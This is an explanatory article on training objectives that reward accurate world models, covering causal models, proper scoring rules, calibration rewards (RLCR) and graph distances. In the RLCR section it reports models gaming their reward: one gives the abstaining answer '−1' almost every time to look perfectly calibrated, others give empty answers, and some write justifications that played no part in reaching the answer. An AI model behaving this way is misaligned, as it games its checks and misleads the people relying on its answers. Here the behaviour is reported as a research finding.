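# Training objectives that reward an accurate model of the world

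## Why a system can succeed with a wrong model of its world

Training an AI system means repeatedly adjusting it to raise its score on some measure, called the training objective. Most objectives in use score results, meaning whether the system finished a task or gave an answer its graders accept. An epistemic objective scores the accuracy of the system's model of its world. The two scores often rise together, because knowing how things work helps a system get things done. But one can rise without the other, as a small example with one lamp and one machine shows.

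Suppose a machine overheats in half of all hours. Heat affects both a warning lamp and whether the machine stops. The lamp is on in 90% of hot hours and 10% of cool ones, and the machine stops at the same rates. At a given temperature, hot or cool, the two are independent. An observer can see the lamp and the stops but has no thermometer.

When the lamp is on, the machine is hot with probability 0.9, and it therefore stops with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. When the lamp is off, the same sum gives 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Over 100 hours the observer sees, on average:

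| | Machine stops | Machine keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 41 hours | 9 hours |
| Lamp off | 9 hours | 41 hours |

Two models fit this table. In the lamp model, the lamp causes the stops, perhaps because its circuit trips a relay. In the heat model, heat causes both. Both models yield the same four numbers, so using either one to predict stops from the lamp gives the right answer in 82% of hours.

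Suppose someone tired of the stops disconnects the lamp, so it stays dark. The lamp model predicts that stops will fall from 50% of hours to 18%, while the heat model correctly predicts no change.

Philosophers have long used a similar case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* takes from Richard Jeffrey. In 1969 he wrote about a fall in air pressure that lowers the mercury in a barometer and then brings a storm. The mercury drops before every storm but doesn't cause any of them. Once the pressure is known, the barometer reading adds nothing to the forecast. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach named this relation screening off. Heat screens off the lamp in the same way, because a hot machine stops in 90% of hours whether the lamp is lit or dark. The example leaves out a thermometer because its readings would have distinguished the two models at once.

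### Reward for results

The environment is everything outside the system that it observes and acts on, here the machine with its heat and its lamp. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) sets out the standard framework. At each step the environment is in some state, which the system may see only in part. The system receives an observation (the lamp) and chooses one of the available actions. Suppose for now that the only actions are to announce "stop" or "no stop" for the coming hour.

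A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions. Zhu writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of action a given the task g and the history h of what the system has seen and done. Task reward scores the result regardless of the beliefs that produced it, for example by giving one point for each correct announcement. Without a thermometer, the best policy is to announce a stop whenever the lamp is on, which earns 0.82 points an hour. Zhu's training goal is the policy with the highest expected sum of such rewards across environments and tasks, and that sum has no term for the accuracy of the system's beliefs.

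The term "world model" is now used loosely. Zhu notes that it covers learned simulators, video generators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. For a training objective, a world model is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict what follows from a situation and an action. It does not have to be a separate component. It should match the true constraints, which are the rules of the environment that determine which outcomes can follow from which actions, and how often. For the machine, these constraints are the 50% and 90% figures and the absence of a wire from the lamp to the motor.

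A system with the lamp model gets the wiring wrong and still collects its 0.82 points. Chang and Geng (2026), in *Epistemic Regret Minimization*, call this spurious success, meaning a correct outcome from an incorrect causal model. They worry that, because each point strengthens whatever produced the announcement, a system can become more committed to the wrong model the longer it succeeds, until conditions change and the model fails. They call this reward entrenchment. They also prove that if a hidden common cause drives both X and Y, and the reward depends only on X and Y, then the reward gives a learner no reason to reject the hypothesis that X causes Y. The observer is in this position, with the lamp as X and the stop as Y.

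Language models can show the same pattern. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes "spurious reasoning", in which a model retrieves or guesses the right answer and then writes a plausible justification that played no part in reaching it. According to *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent that can call tools may run a search because a surface feature of the prompt was correlated with reward in training, ignore the results, and still answer correctly. A reward based only on the final answer treats both behaviours the same as sound reasoning. Benchmarks have the same problem. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a high score in a game-like test may come from a memorised policy, with little grasp of the environment.

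### Causes and interventions

The two models of the machine agree about everything the observer has seen, so they must differ in something other than the observed frequencies. A causal model describes which variables determine which others, and how. It is usually drawn as a graph with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The heat model has two arrows, heat → lamp and heat → stop, and the lamp model has lamp → stop.

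The arrows add predictions about interventions. An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it and leaving the other mechanisms alone. The notation do(X = x) means that X is set to x, rather than merely observed to equal x. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains, observing a variable gives information about its causes, but setting it does not, because setting it breaks the arrows that lead into it. For example, a lamp that has gone dark by itself is evidence that the machine is cool, but if someone has unplugged the lamp, its being dark is no evidence of the machine's temperature.

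The calculation follows a simple rule. In the heat model the probability of any combination of heat, lamp and stop is a product of three factors:

P(heat, lamp, stop) = P(heat) × P(lamp | heat) × P(stop | heat)

Deleting the factor for the lamp and keeping the rest gives the effect of do(lamp = off). The probability of a stop is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, as it was before. The lamp model has only two factors, P(lamp) × P(stop | lamp), so deleting the first leaves P(stop | lamp = off), which is 0.18.

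Mistaking a correlation for a causal effect can lead to a bad decision. *Causal Models* gives the example of a woman named Cheryl, who has a potassium deficiency with probability 0.2. With the deficiency, she has a 90% chance of eating a banana and a 90% chance of getting a migraine. Without it, each chance is 10%. She therefore gets a migraine on about 65% of the days she eats a banana and 12% of the days she doesn't. But bananas don't cause her migraines, so if she decides for herself whether to eat one, her risk is 26% either way. If she took the difference between 65% and 12% for the effect of bananas, she would give them up without lowering her risk.

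The damage can go further when a system acts. *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a dog that can push a barometer to a high reading by touching it. The touch doesn't change the weather, but it cuts the link from pressure to reading, so the barometer becomes useless as an indicator. Similarly, if the system at the machine could also unplug the lamp and were rewarded for hours without a stop, the lamp model would lead it to pull the plug. The machine would still stop in 50% of hours, and the accuracy of forecasts from the lamp would fall from 82% to 50%.

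### Belief and the cost of a wrong one

Most of what a system learns is uncertain, so its beliefs are probabilities. A prior is the belief held before seeing a piece of evidence, and the posterior is the belief after updating on it. Before the system looks at the lamp, its prior that the machine is hot is 50%. If it then sees that the lamp is lit, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of (0.9 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 90%.

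Whole models can have priors and posteriors too. Someone who starts at even odds between the lamp model and the heat model, and then only watches, will still be at even odds after a thousand hours, because the two models give every observation the same probability.

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a distribution as the average surprise of its outcomes, in bits: H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. Without seeing the lamp, an observer is just as uncertain about whether the machine will stop. Seeing the lamp reduces the entropy to 0.68 bits, so the lamp is informative even though it causes nothing.

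The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, is the cost of believing the wrong distribution. For an event with true probability p and believed probability q, the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives

kl(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

and logarithms to base 2 put the result in bits. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) explains it through codes: it is the number of extra bits per symbol that a sender uses, on average, with a code built for the wrong frequencies. The divergence is zero only when belief and truth coincide, and it is infinite if the believer had ruled out something that can happen. Swapping p and q generally changes the value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

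With the lamp connected, the lamp model's forecasts match the true frequencies, so its KL divergence is zero. With the lamp disconnected, the true probability of a stop is 0.5 but the lamp model's is 0.18, which gives a divergence of 0.38 bits per hour. The lamp model is wrong in both cases, but the divergence rises above zero only when someone asks about, or brings about, a condition under which the two models give different probabilities.

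### What an epistemic objective can score

A task reward has a natural measure, such as whether the machine stopped, but a reward for the quality of a world model does not. For models that predict the next state of a text environment, the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that the designer has to decide which property of a prediction the reward should measure. More broadly, a designer can score the system's predictions, an explicit structure the system writes down, or its degrees of belief.

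The most direct way to reward an accurate model is to score the system's predictions. The system states a probability, and a proper scoring rule (one under which a forecaster does best on average by reporting its real belief) scores it against the actual outcome. But the lamp model and the heat model score the same on the data in the table, and better scoring can't separate them until the system is asked different questions.

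Scoring explicit structure means grading the model's graph directly and deducting credit for an arrow from lamp to stop, so the lamp model scores lower even when its forecasts are perfect. This requires either the true graph, which is seldom available outside simulations, or the results of interventions.

Scoring degrees of belief means measuring how close the system's probabilities are to the posterior that its prior and data justify. This posterior can differ from the truth. The watcher who considers the two models equally likely should forecast a stop after disconnection with probability 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.34. The true figure is 0.5, but 0.34 is the right answer given that prior and evidence, and a confident 0.5 would be a lucky guess. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use a posterior of this kind as the training target in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*.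 They call a predictor honest if it approximates that posterior, and they accept that an honest predictor can be mistaken when it has little data or a bad prior.

### Reasons to want one, and a doubt

The most common argument is that conditions may change. A system trained while the lamp was connected may have to work after someone has moved the lamp, replaced it or cut its wire. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) makes this precise using regret, the gap between a policy's average reward and that of the best policy. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent whose regret stays low across a large enough set of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The proof covers tasks like forecasting, where the agent's decision does not alter the environment.

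That theorem can also support the opposing view, that accuracy needs no separate score. If wide competence requires an accurate model, then rewarding a system on enough varied tasks might produce one. *General agents contain world models* (2025) argues along similar lines for agents that pursue many goals. Neither result guarantees an accurate model when training lacks that variety, as with a system that has only ever worked with the lamp connected.

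Honesty is a separate reason to reward accuracy. Bengio and colleagues object to training on human approval because it rewards an output for its effect on the people who judge it. If the plant manager who grades the system believes in the lamp model, training rewards the system for agreeing. Under their proposal, the predictor's answers would depend on its prior, the class of models it can represent and its data, and training would not reward it for how people receive those answers. They also expect such a predictor to be useful for forecasting, generating hypotheses and scientific work generally. The case for accuracy is simplest in such work, because an engineer who asks why the machine keeps stopping wants the cause, and a system can forecast stops well from the lamp without identifying it.

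The main doubt is that modelling everything accurately may waste a system's limited capacity. Zhu stresses that a model need not capture every aspect of its environment to be useful. An objective that rewards predicting the next camera image of the machine also rewards predicting the dust on its casing and the shadows on the floor, which may fill far more of the image than the lamp does. Some empirical evidence also supports caution. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that more accurate prediction of the next observation did not by itself explain agents' gains on their tasks.

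Even the lamp model's error is harmless as long as nobody touches the lamp. Whether the error is worth removing depends on what people will later ask the system or have it do, and a designer often has to choose the objective before knowing that.

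## Scoring predictions

A scoring rule turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number. Some rules that sound fair reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose the penalty is the gap between forecast and outcome, with a stop counted as 1 and no stop as 0. When the lamp is on, the machine stops with probability 0.82. A forecaster who says 82% expects a penalty of 0.82 × 0.18 + 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.295, while one who says 100% expects 0.18, so forecasters do better under this rule by exaggerating.

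Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast has a better expected score than the probability the forecaster believes. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) describes this as "honesty is the best policy." The rule is strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

For training, it matters whether a scoring rule is strictly proper or only proper. According to *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory*, almost any decision problem can be turned into a proper scoring rule by scoring each forecast on the result of acting on it. For example, a rule might give one point for each correct announcement of "stop" or "no stop". Forecasts of 60% and 82% both lead to the announcement "stop", so they earn the same points. This rule is proper but not strictly proper, and a system gains nothing under it by learning which of the two numbers is right.

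The best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. With a forecast q and an outcome a of 1 or 0, the penalty is (q − a)². If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²
= (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

Only the first term depends on the forecast, and it is zero only when q = p. When the lamp is on, a forecast of 82% has an average penalty of 0.148, compared with 0.18 for a forecast of 100% and 0.25 for 50%. The proof assumes that p is fixed, so it does not cover forecasts that change the event they predict.

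The log score is −log of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A forecast of 82% that the machine will stop scores 0.29 bits if it stops and 2.47 bits if it keeps running. For a series of observations, the product of the probabilities a model gave is its probability for the whole dataset, called the likelihood. The log of that product is the sum of the individual logs, so minimising the average log score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, as *Learning high-dimensional graphical models with regularized quadratic scoring* (2018) notes. Language models are first trained this way, learning to give high probability to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Their basic training therefore already uses a strictly proper rule, although the predictions it scores are of text.

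Both scores split into a part that no forecaster can avoid and a part that measures error. For the Brier score these are p(1 − p) and (q − p)², and for the log score they are entropy and KL divergence. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) shows more generally that, under mild conditions, any strictly concave function of the forecast distribution can take the place of entropy and produce a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many to choose from. The best forecast is the same under all of them, but the penalties for other forecasts differ. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit.

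### Calibration and resolution

A good average score can come from knowing a lot or from being modest about knowing little. In 1973 Allan Murphy published a way to separate the two, which *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes as the first decomposition of a score. He grouped forecasts by the probability stated and wrote

average Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

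Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated probability and how often the event then happened. Despite its name, a low value is good, and zero means perfect calibration. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency. The machine stops in half of all hours, so its uncertainty term is 0.25 for everyone. Five forecasters at the machine would score as follows:

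| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 82% with the lamp on, 18% with it off | 0 | 0.1024 | 0.1476 |
| Says 95% with the lamp on, 5% with it off | 0.0169 | 0.1024 | 0.1645 |
| Says 18% with the lamp on, 82% with it off | 0.4096 | 0.1024 | 0.5572 |
| Has a thermometer, says 90% if hot, 10% if cool | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

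The forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but knows only the overall rate of stops, while the one with the thermometer is no better calibrated but can tell when a stop is more likely. They differ in resolution, which *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) describes as the part of the uncertainty that the forecasts explain. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that a forecast beats the constant one only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) proved that every strictly proper score, including the Brier score, can be split into reliability, resolution and uncertainty.

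High resolution is not enough either. The fourth forecaster has the same resolution as the second despite reading the lamp backwards. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always outputs the opposite of the truth and so has the highest possible resolution and the worst reliability.

Miscalibration is the easier fault to repair. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can replace the third forecaster's 95% with 82%, or reverse the fourth forecaster's probabilities. This kind of correction doesn't help the first forecaster, who gives the same number every hour. A training result that reports only better calibration may therefore mean that the model attaches more accurate probabilities to its forecasts without knowing any more than before.

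### Adding calibration to a correctness reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by sampling its outputs, scoring each one with a reward and making the high-scoring ones more likely. For language models that reason step by step, the usual reward is 1 if the final answer matches a key and 0 if it doesn't. This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Since a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both score 0, RLVR encourages guessing and doesn't reward the model for stating how confident it is.

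Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q along with its answer. They call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, and its reward is

c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A fully confident answer earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

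A model can be perfectly calibrated while giving answers it knows to be wrong, if it states zero confidence, but it gets the highest expected reward by giving the answer most likely to be right. If an answer has probability p of being right, the Brier term makes q = p the best confidence to state, and the expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p². An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns 0.36 on average, one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, and a deliberate error earns 0.

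The log score does not have this property. With honest confidence and natural logarithms, the expected reward becomes p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). An answer sure to be wrong earns 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right earns about −0.19. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance does worse than a deliberate error. To prevent this, the bonus for correctness must be at least as large as the difference between the penalty for being right and the penalty for being wrong at the same confidence q. For the Brier score this difference is 1 − 2q, so a bonus of 1 is always enough. For the log score it is ln((1 − q)/q), which grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no finite bonus is large enough.

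Damani and colleagues confirmed the prediction in a small task. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and was asked to predict the next one, but it could also answer "−1" with zero confidence. After training with the log score, it gave that answer almost every time, which made it perfectly calibrated with an accuracy of zero. With the Brier score, it was right 34.4% of the time and well calibrated. The log score didn't cause this failure on a realistic question-answering task, where accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier score. Whether a model learns to use this loophole seems to depend on the task, and they suspect it also depends on model size.

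Dropping the correctness term altogether was worse. When a model that RLVR had already made accurate was then rewarded only for its Brier score, its accuracy on the realistic task fell to zero, because it gave empty or trivial answers with no confidence in them. Applying the reward only to the part of the output that discusses and states confidence prevented this.

### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters. One version trained on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of the needed paragraphs, so some questions had no answer in the text. Another version trained on 15,000 maths problems with numerical answers. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, analysed what might be wrong with it and then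 stated a confidence.

The comparison included a model trained on correctness alone. It also included that same model paired with a second language model, which was trained on the log score to estimate whether each answer was right. Calibration error here means expected calibration error. To calculate it, the researchers sorted answers into ten bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. "Other tasks" are question-answering datasets not used in training, six for the HotpotQA models and five for the maths models.

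| Training | Accuracy, same task | Calibration error, same task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: none | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA: correctness, plus second model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths: none | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
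| Maths: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths: correctness, plus second model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Maths: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the tasks it trained on, RLCR made the model's stated confidences far more trustworthy with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, RLCR left the model better calibrated than it was before any reinforcement learning, while training on correctness alone made calibration worse. An error of 0.21 or 0.25 is still large, because it means that stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by more than 20 percentage points on average.

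AUROC, which is separate from calibration error, is the probability that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. On HotpotQA, AUROC rose from 0.50 with the correctness reward to 0.69 with RLCR, so the model had learned something about which of its answers were right. On maths, RLCR reached only 0.67, while the second model reached 0.78 with the same calibration error.

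Calibration error can be misleading when taken alone. On CommonsenseQA, one of the unfamiliar datasets, the HotpotQA model trained on correctness had an error of just 0.09, against 0.30 for RLCR. Its error was low because it stated high confidence in every answer and happened to be right about 90% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.50, against 0.73 for RLCR. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, it again stated high confidence but was only 12% accurate, so its error was 0.88, against 0.34 for RLCR. RLCR was 91% accurate on CommonsenseQA and 12% accurate on SimpleQA. With errors this large, its confidence must have been mostly too low on CommonsenseQA and mostly too high on SimpleQA.

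The reward seems to matter more than the written analysis of uncertainty. Asking the correctness-only model for such an analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while an RLCR model told to skip the analysis had an error of 0.09. In tests with other models, RLCR cut the HotpotQA error from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for the newer Qwen3-8B. The better confidences also helped in choosing among several sampled answers to a question, since weighting each answer's vote by its stated confidence gave higher accuracy than a simple majority vote.

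### Several answers with a probability each

A single answer with a confidence gives little information about the alternatives. A doctor who gives pneumonia a 40% chance also needs to know what makes up the other 60%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extended RLCR to sets of answers. The model lists K different answers with a confidence for each, and its reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty across all K. If the confidences are honest, this reward rises with the probability of each listed answer, so the model again does best by listing the most likely answers.

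They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers at a time on three kinds of problem. The table compares this model with single-answer RLCR, sampled three times to make a set.

| Task | Correct answers per set, one-answer training | Correct answers per set, three-answer training | First answer correct, one-answer training | First answer correct, three-answer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical diagnosis (DDXPlus) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 55% | 43% |
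| HotpotQA with paragraphs missing | 0.22 | 0.27 | 17% | 19% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.89 | 1.38 | 27% | 48% |

The model produced more correct answers on every task, and on the programs it used about half as many tokens. In diagnosis, the wider coverage came with a less accurate first choice, so someone who will act on a single diagnosis might reasonably prefer the old training.

Calibration was good in diagnosis, where the error for the first answer was 0.01, but poor on HotpotQA, where it was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for single-answer RLCR. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though fewer than 30% of its sets contained the right answer. A calibrated total would usually have been well below 1. Training did not remove this tendency even though the reward penalised it, which shows that a proper score does not guarantee that a model will learn the forecasts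 that score best.

### Scoring the predicted next state

Developers usually train models to predict an environment's next state by maximizing the likelihood of each token. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLVR-World* that this objective can diverge from what users want. In their robot videos, about a fifth of the tokens in each frame matched those in the previous frame, and they suspect that this encouraged the model to copy frames instead of predicting movement.

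The method starts with a model already trained to maximize likelihood and samples a group of predictions for the same situation. It decodes each prediction into a state, such as a web page or a video frame, and scores it against the true next state using the measure that matters for the task. Training then makes the predictions that score above the group's average more likely.

In text games, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained to predict the exact state of the game after an action such as cleaning a dish. Accuracy rose from 32.9% after supervised training to 57.0% with a simple right-or-wrong reward, and to 63.2% with a reward designed for the games. That nearly matched GPT-4, a much larger model from 2023, at 64.8%. Most of the gain came from actions that change nothing, where accuracy rose from 38.9% to 83.7%. For actions that do change something, accuracy rose only from 24.2%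 to 33.8%, well short of GPT-4's 51.6%.

For web pages, the reward was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted changes that were correct with the share of real changes that the model predicted. The score rose from 49.9% to 65.1%. An agent that used the model to preview its actions completed only slightly more of its tasks, 14.3% instead of 12.1%.

In robot video, the model predicted seven frames ahead. A few hundred training steps with the new method improved its score on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference, by 9.2% and reduced the share of predictions with repeated frames from 48.6% to 9.9%. Continuing likelihood training for another 150,000 steps instead lowered LPIPS only from 14.8 to 14.5, compared with 13.4 for the new method.

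These rewards, however, grade one sampled state instead of a probability, so they are not proper scoring rules. Suppose a world model of the machine earns a point whenever its sampled prediction matches what happens. With the lamp on, the machine stops in 82% of hours. A model that predicts a stop 82% of the time matches in about 70% of hours, while one that always predicts a stop matches in 82%. Like the plain gap at the start of this section, a reward for exact matches encourages exaggeration. It favours always predicting the most likely next state, which discards the information about how often each state occurs.

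One result from the video experiments fits this worry. The model trained with the new method did better with one prediction than the original did with its best of five, but the original did better when each model was scored on its best of 100. This may be because the original's predictions covered more of the possible outcomes. Wu and colleagues also trained versions on five different visual measures and found that each version generally scored best on the measure it was trained on, so the choice of measure determines which kind of accuracy improves.

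### When direct training is enough

Reinforcement learning is a roundabout way to apply a scoring rule. If the true answer is known and the model gives a probability to each option, training can reduce the penalty directly. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, make this objection while describing a small model that routes legal documents to departments. They consider a scheme that samples option a with the model's own probability pₐ and pays a reward of cₐ − pₐ, where cₐ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. Standard reinforcement learning multiplies that reward by ∇log pₐ, the change in the model's parameters that makes the option more likely. Averaged over the options, the update is

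Σ pₐ(cₐ − pₐ) ∇log pₐ
= Σ (cₐ − pₐ) ∇pₐ
= −½ ∇ Σ (pₐ − cₐ)²

The last line is half the update from training directly on the Brier score. The first step of the derivation uses the identity p∇log p = ∇p. On average, the two methods move the model in the same direction, but sampling adds noise because each update depends on which option is drawn. This noise has no benefit when the labels are known.

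Reinforcement learning is still necessary when the system sees only the outcome of its own action. In an example from Antunes and colleagues, a document is sent to one department, and the result shows whether that department was right but not which other one would have been. For language models that write free text, Damani and colleagues note that listing and scoring every possible answer is generally impractical, and there is no answer key for the reasoning that leads to the answer. Measures such as an exact match between web pages are also hard to train on directly, because they jump between right and wrong and so provide no gradient.

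The objection applies to part of RLCR. Its answers need reinforcement learning, but its confidences could be trained directly, as the second model's were in the comparison. On maths, that model was better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR did better on unfamiliar tasks and needed only one model. The algebra doesn't address these advantages because it concerns the training objective, not how well the trained model generalizes.

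### Situations that the score leaves out

Every score in this section is an average over the questions or situations that the designer sampled. A proper rule makes the true probability the best forecast for each of them, but it gives no incentive to forecast anything else accurately. Calibration can also fail to carry over from one dataset to another. After Antunes and colleagues used synthetic data to adjust their model's confidences, its calibration error on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.188 to 0.033 on similar synthetic data. But on a public dataset of user requests, the same adjustment raised the average log penalty from 0.123 to 0.232. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their gains extend to actions unlike those in the training data.

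Rare situations have little effect on the average score even when the sample includes them. Suppose the lamp is unplugged in one hour out of 100 and the forecaster knows when. In that hour the lamp model predicts 18% when the true probability is 50%, which adds 0.1024 to its expected Brier penalty. Averaged over all 100 hours, this adds about 0.001 to a penalty near 0.15 that even the heat model can't avoid without a thermometer. A designer could give unplugged hours more weight by sampling them more often, but would first have to suspect that the plug matters.

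## Scoring the causal structure

No forecasting score can distinguish the lamp model from the heat model while the lamp stays plugged in. Grading the causal graph could distinguish them, but only if someone knows which arrows are wrong, and passive observation reveals less about that than one might expect.

Judea Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about the world into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Forecasting stops from the lamp involves association, while forecasting them after someone unplugs the lamp involves intervention. A counterfactual question concerns a single past case. If the machine stopped this morning with the lamp on, would it have stopped had someone unplugged the lamp the night before? *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives the example of asking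 whether it was the aspirin that stopped a headache.

Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that the answers at one level almost never determine the answers at the next. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) states the theorem in terms of measure: the exceptions have measure zero among all causal models, so a model drawn at random would practically never be one. The step from association to intervention has no exceptions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) shows that passive data never determine the effects of every intervention unless the modeller adds assumptions. Equivalently, according to *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023), every model that fits the passive data has a rival that fits them equally well but predicts different effects of interventions, as with the lamp model and the heat model.

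Even a complete set of experiments can leave counterfactual questions unanswered. Suppose the lamp model were true, with stops in 82% of hours when someone forces the lamp on and 18% when someone forces it off. Two versions of this model agree with every experiment but give different probabilities that a stop seen with the lamp on would also have happened with it off. In the first, every hour that would bring a stop with the lamp off would also bring one with it on, so the probability is 0.18/0.82, or 22%. In the second, no hour would bring a stop both ways, so the probability is zero.

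Assumptions can close these gaps, but they can also lead to wrong answers. According to *Learning Structural Causal Models through Deep Generative Models* (2024), a causal question is identifiable from some kind of data if all models in the class under consideration that agree on those data also agree on the answer. Suppose a designer considers only models without hidden common causes, and knows that stops don't light the lamp. The passive data then identify the effect of unplugging the lamp as a fall in stops to 18%. This answer is wrong because the assumption of no hidden common causes excluded heat.

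### Which differences should count

A thermometer would rule out the lamp model, but three graphs would still fit the readings:

- heat → lamp and heat → stop
- lamp → heat → stop
- stop → heat → lamp

All three graphs imply that lamp and stop are independent once the temperature is known, and no other independence. Graphs that imply the same independences are Markov equivalent, and without further assumptions no amount of passive data is enough to distinguish them. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, note that some methods for inferring graphs therefore return the whole class of equivalent graphs.

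Experiments shrink the class by ruling out graphs. If the lamp heated the machine, unplugging the lamp would leave the machine hot in only 10% of hours, but anyone who tries this will find it still hot in 50%. The first and third graphs imply the same result for unplugging the lamp, so ruling out the third takes another experiment, such as stopping the machine by hand and checking whether its temperature changes.

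Some differences between models should not affect a score. Suppose one model of a spring has each kilogram of mass stretching it by 1 cm, while another has each pound stretching it by 0.45 cm. The models measure the cause in different units, but they predict the same stretch for every weight that anyone might hang or remove. *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models* (2022) describes the same freedom of scale for hidden variables that a system has to infer. Rescaling such a variable leaves the data unchanged if the equations that use it change to match, and in general it does not affect which variables cause which. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) adds that the order of the hidden variables is also arbitrary. It proves that causal influence, a measure of the strength of each causal arrow, stays the same when the variables are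 rescaled or reordered, so a score could include strength without penalising the choice of units.

The direction of a causal arrow can depend on the point of view. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) gives the example of two billiard balls colliding. An observer at rest beside ball B sees ball A launch B, while an observer moving with A sees B launch A. The paper also describes a ring of dominoes in which each one can knock over either neighbour, so the causal graph depends on which domino someone pushes and in which direction.

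The target for a structural score is therefore the class of models that agree about the effects of interventions people might make, whatever names and units they use. Lange and Kording would loosen this target further, arguing that research should focus less on guarantees of recovering the true model and more on models that are good enough to act on. The ideal gas law, for example, predicts what happens when someone compresses or heats a gas, even though it doesn't describe molecules.

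### Distances between graphs

In a simulation the designer knows the true graph and can measure how far a proposed graph is from it. The usual measure is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), which counts the pairs of variables whose connection differs between the two graphs. A missing arrow, an extra arrow and a reversed arrow each add one.

Peters and Bühlmann proposed the structural intervention distance (SID) because SHD ignores what the graph is for. SID counts the ordered pairs of variables (X, Y) for which the proposed graph can give the wrong distribution of Y after someone sets X. If the graph shows Y as a direct cause of X, it predicts no change in Y. Otherwise the prediction comes from passive data by the formula

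P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, z) P(z)

where z runs over the values of X's direct causes in the proposed graph.

The two distances can disagree, as in the example of the machine. Its true graph has heat → lamp and heat → stop. One proposed graph adds an arrow from lamp to stop, and another reverses the arrow between heat and lamp.

| | True graph | Extra arrow lamp → stop | Reversed arrow lamp → heat |
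|---|---|---|---|
| Someone unplugs the lamp: hot hours | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Someone unplugs the lamp: stops | 50% | 50% | 18% |
| Someone heats the machine: lamp on | 90% | 90% | 50% |
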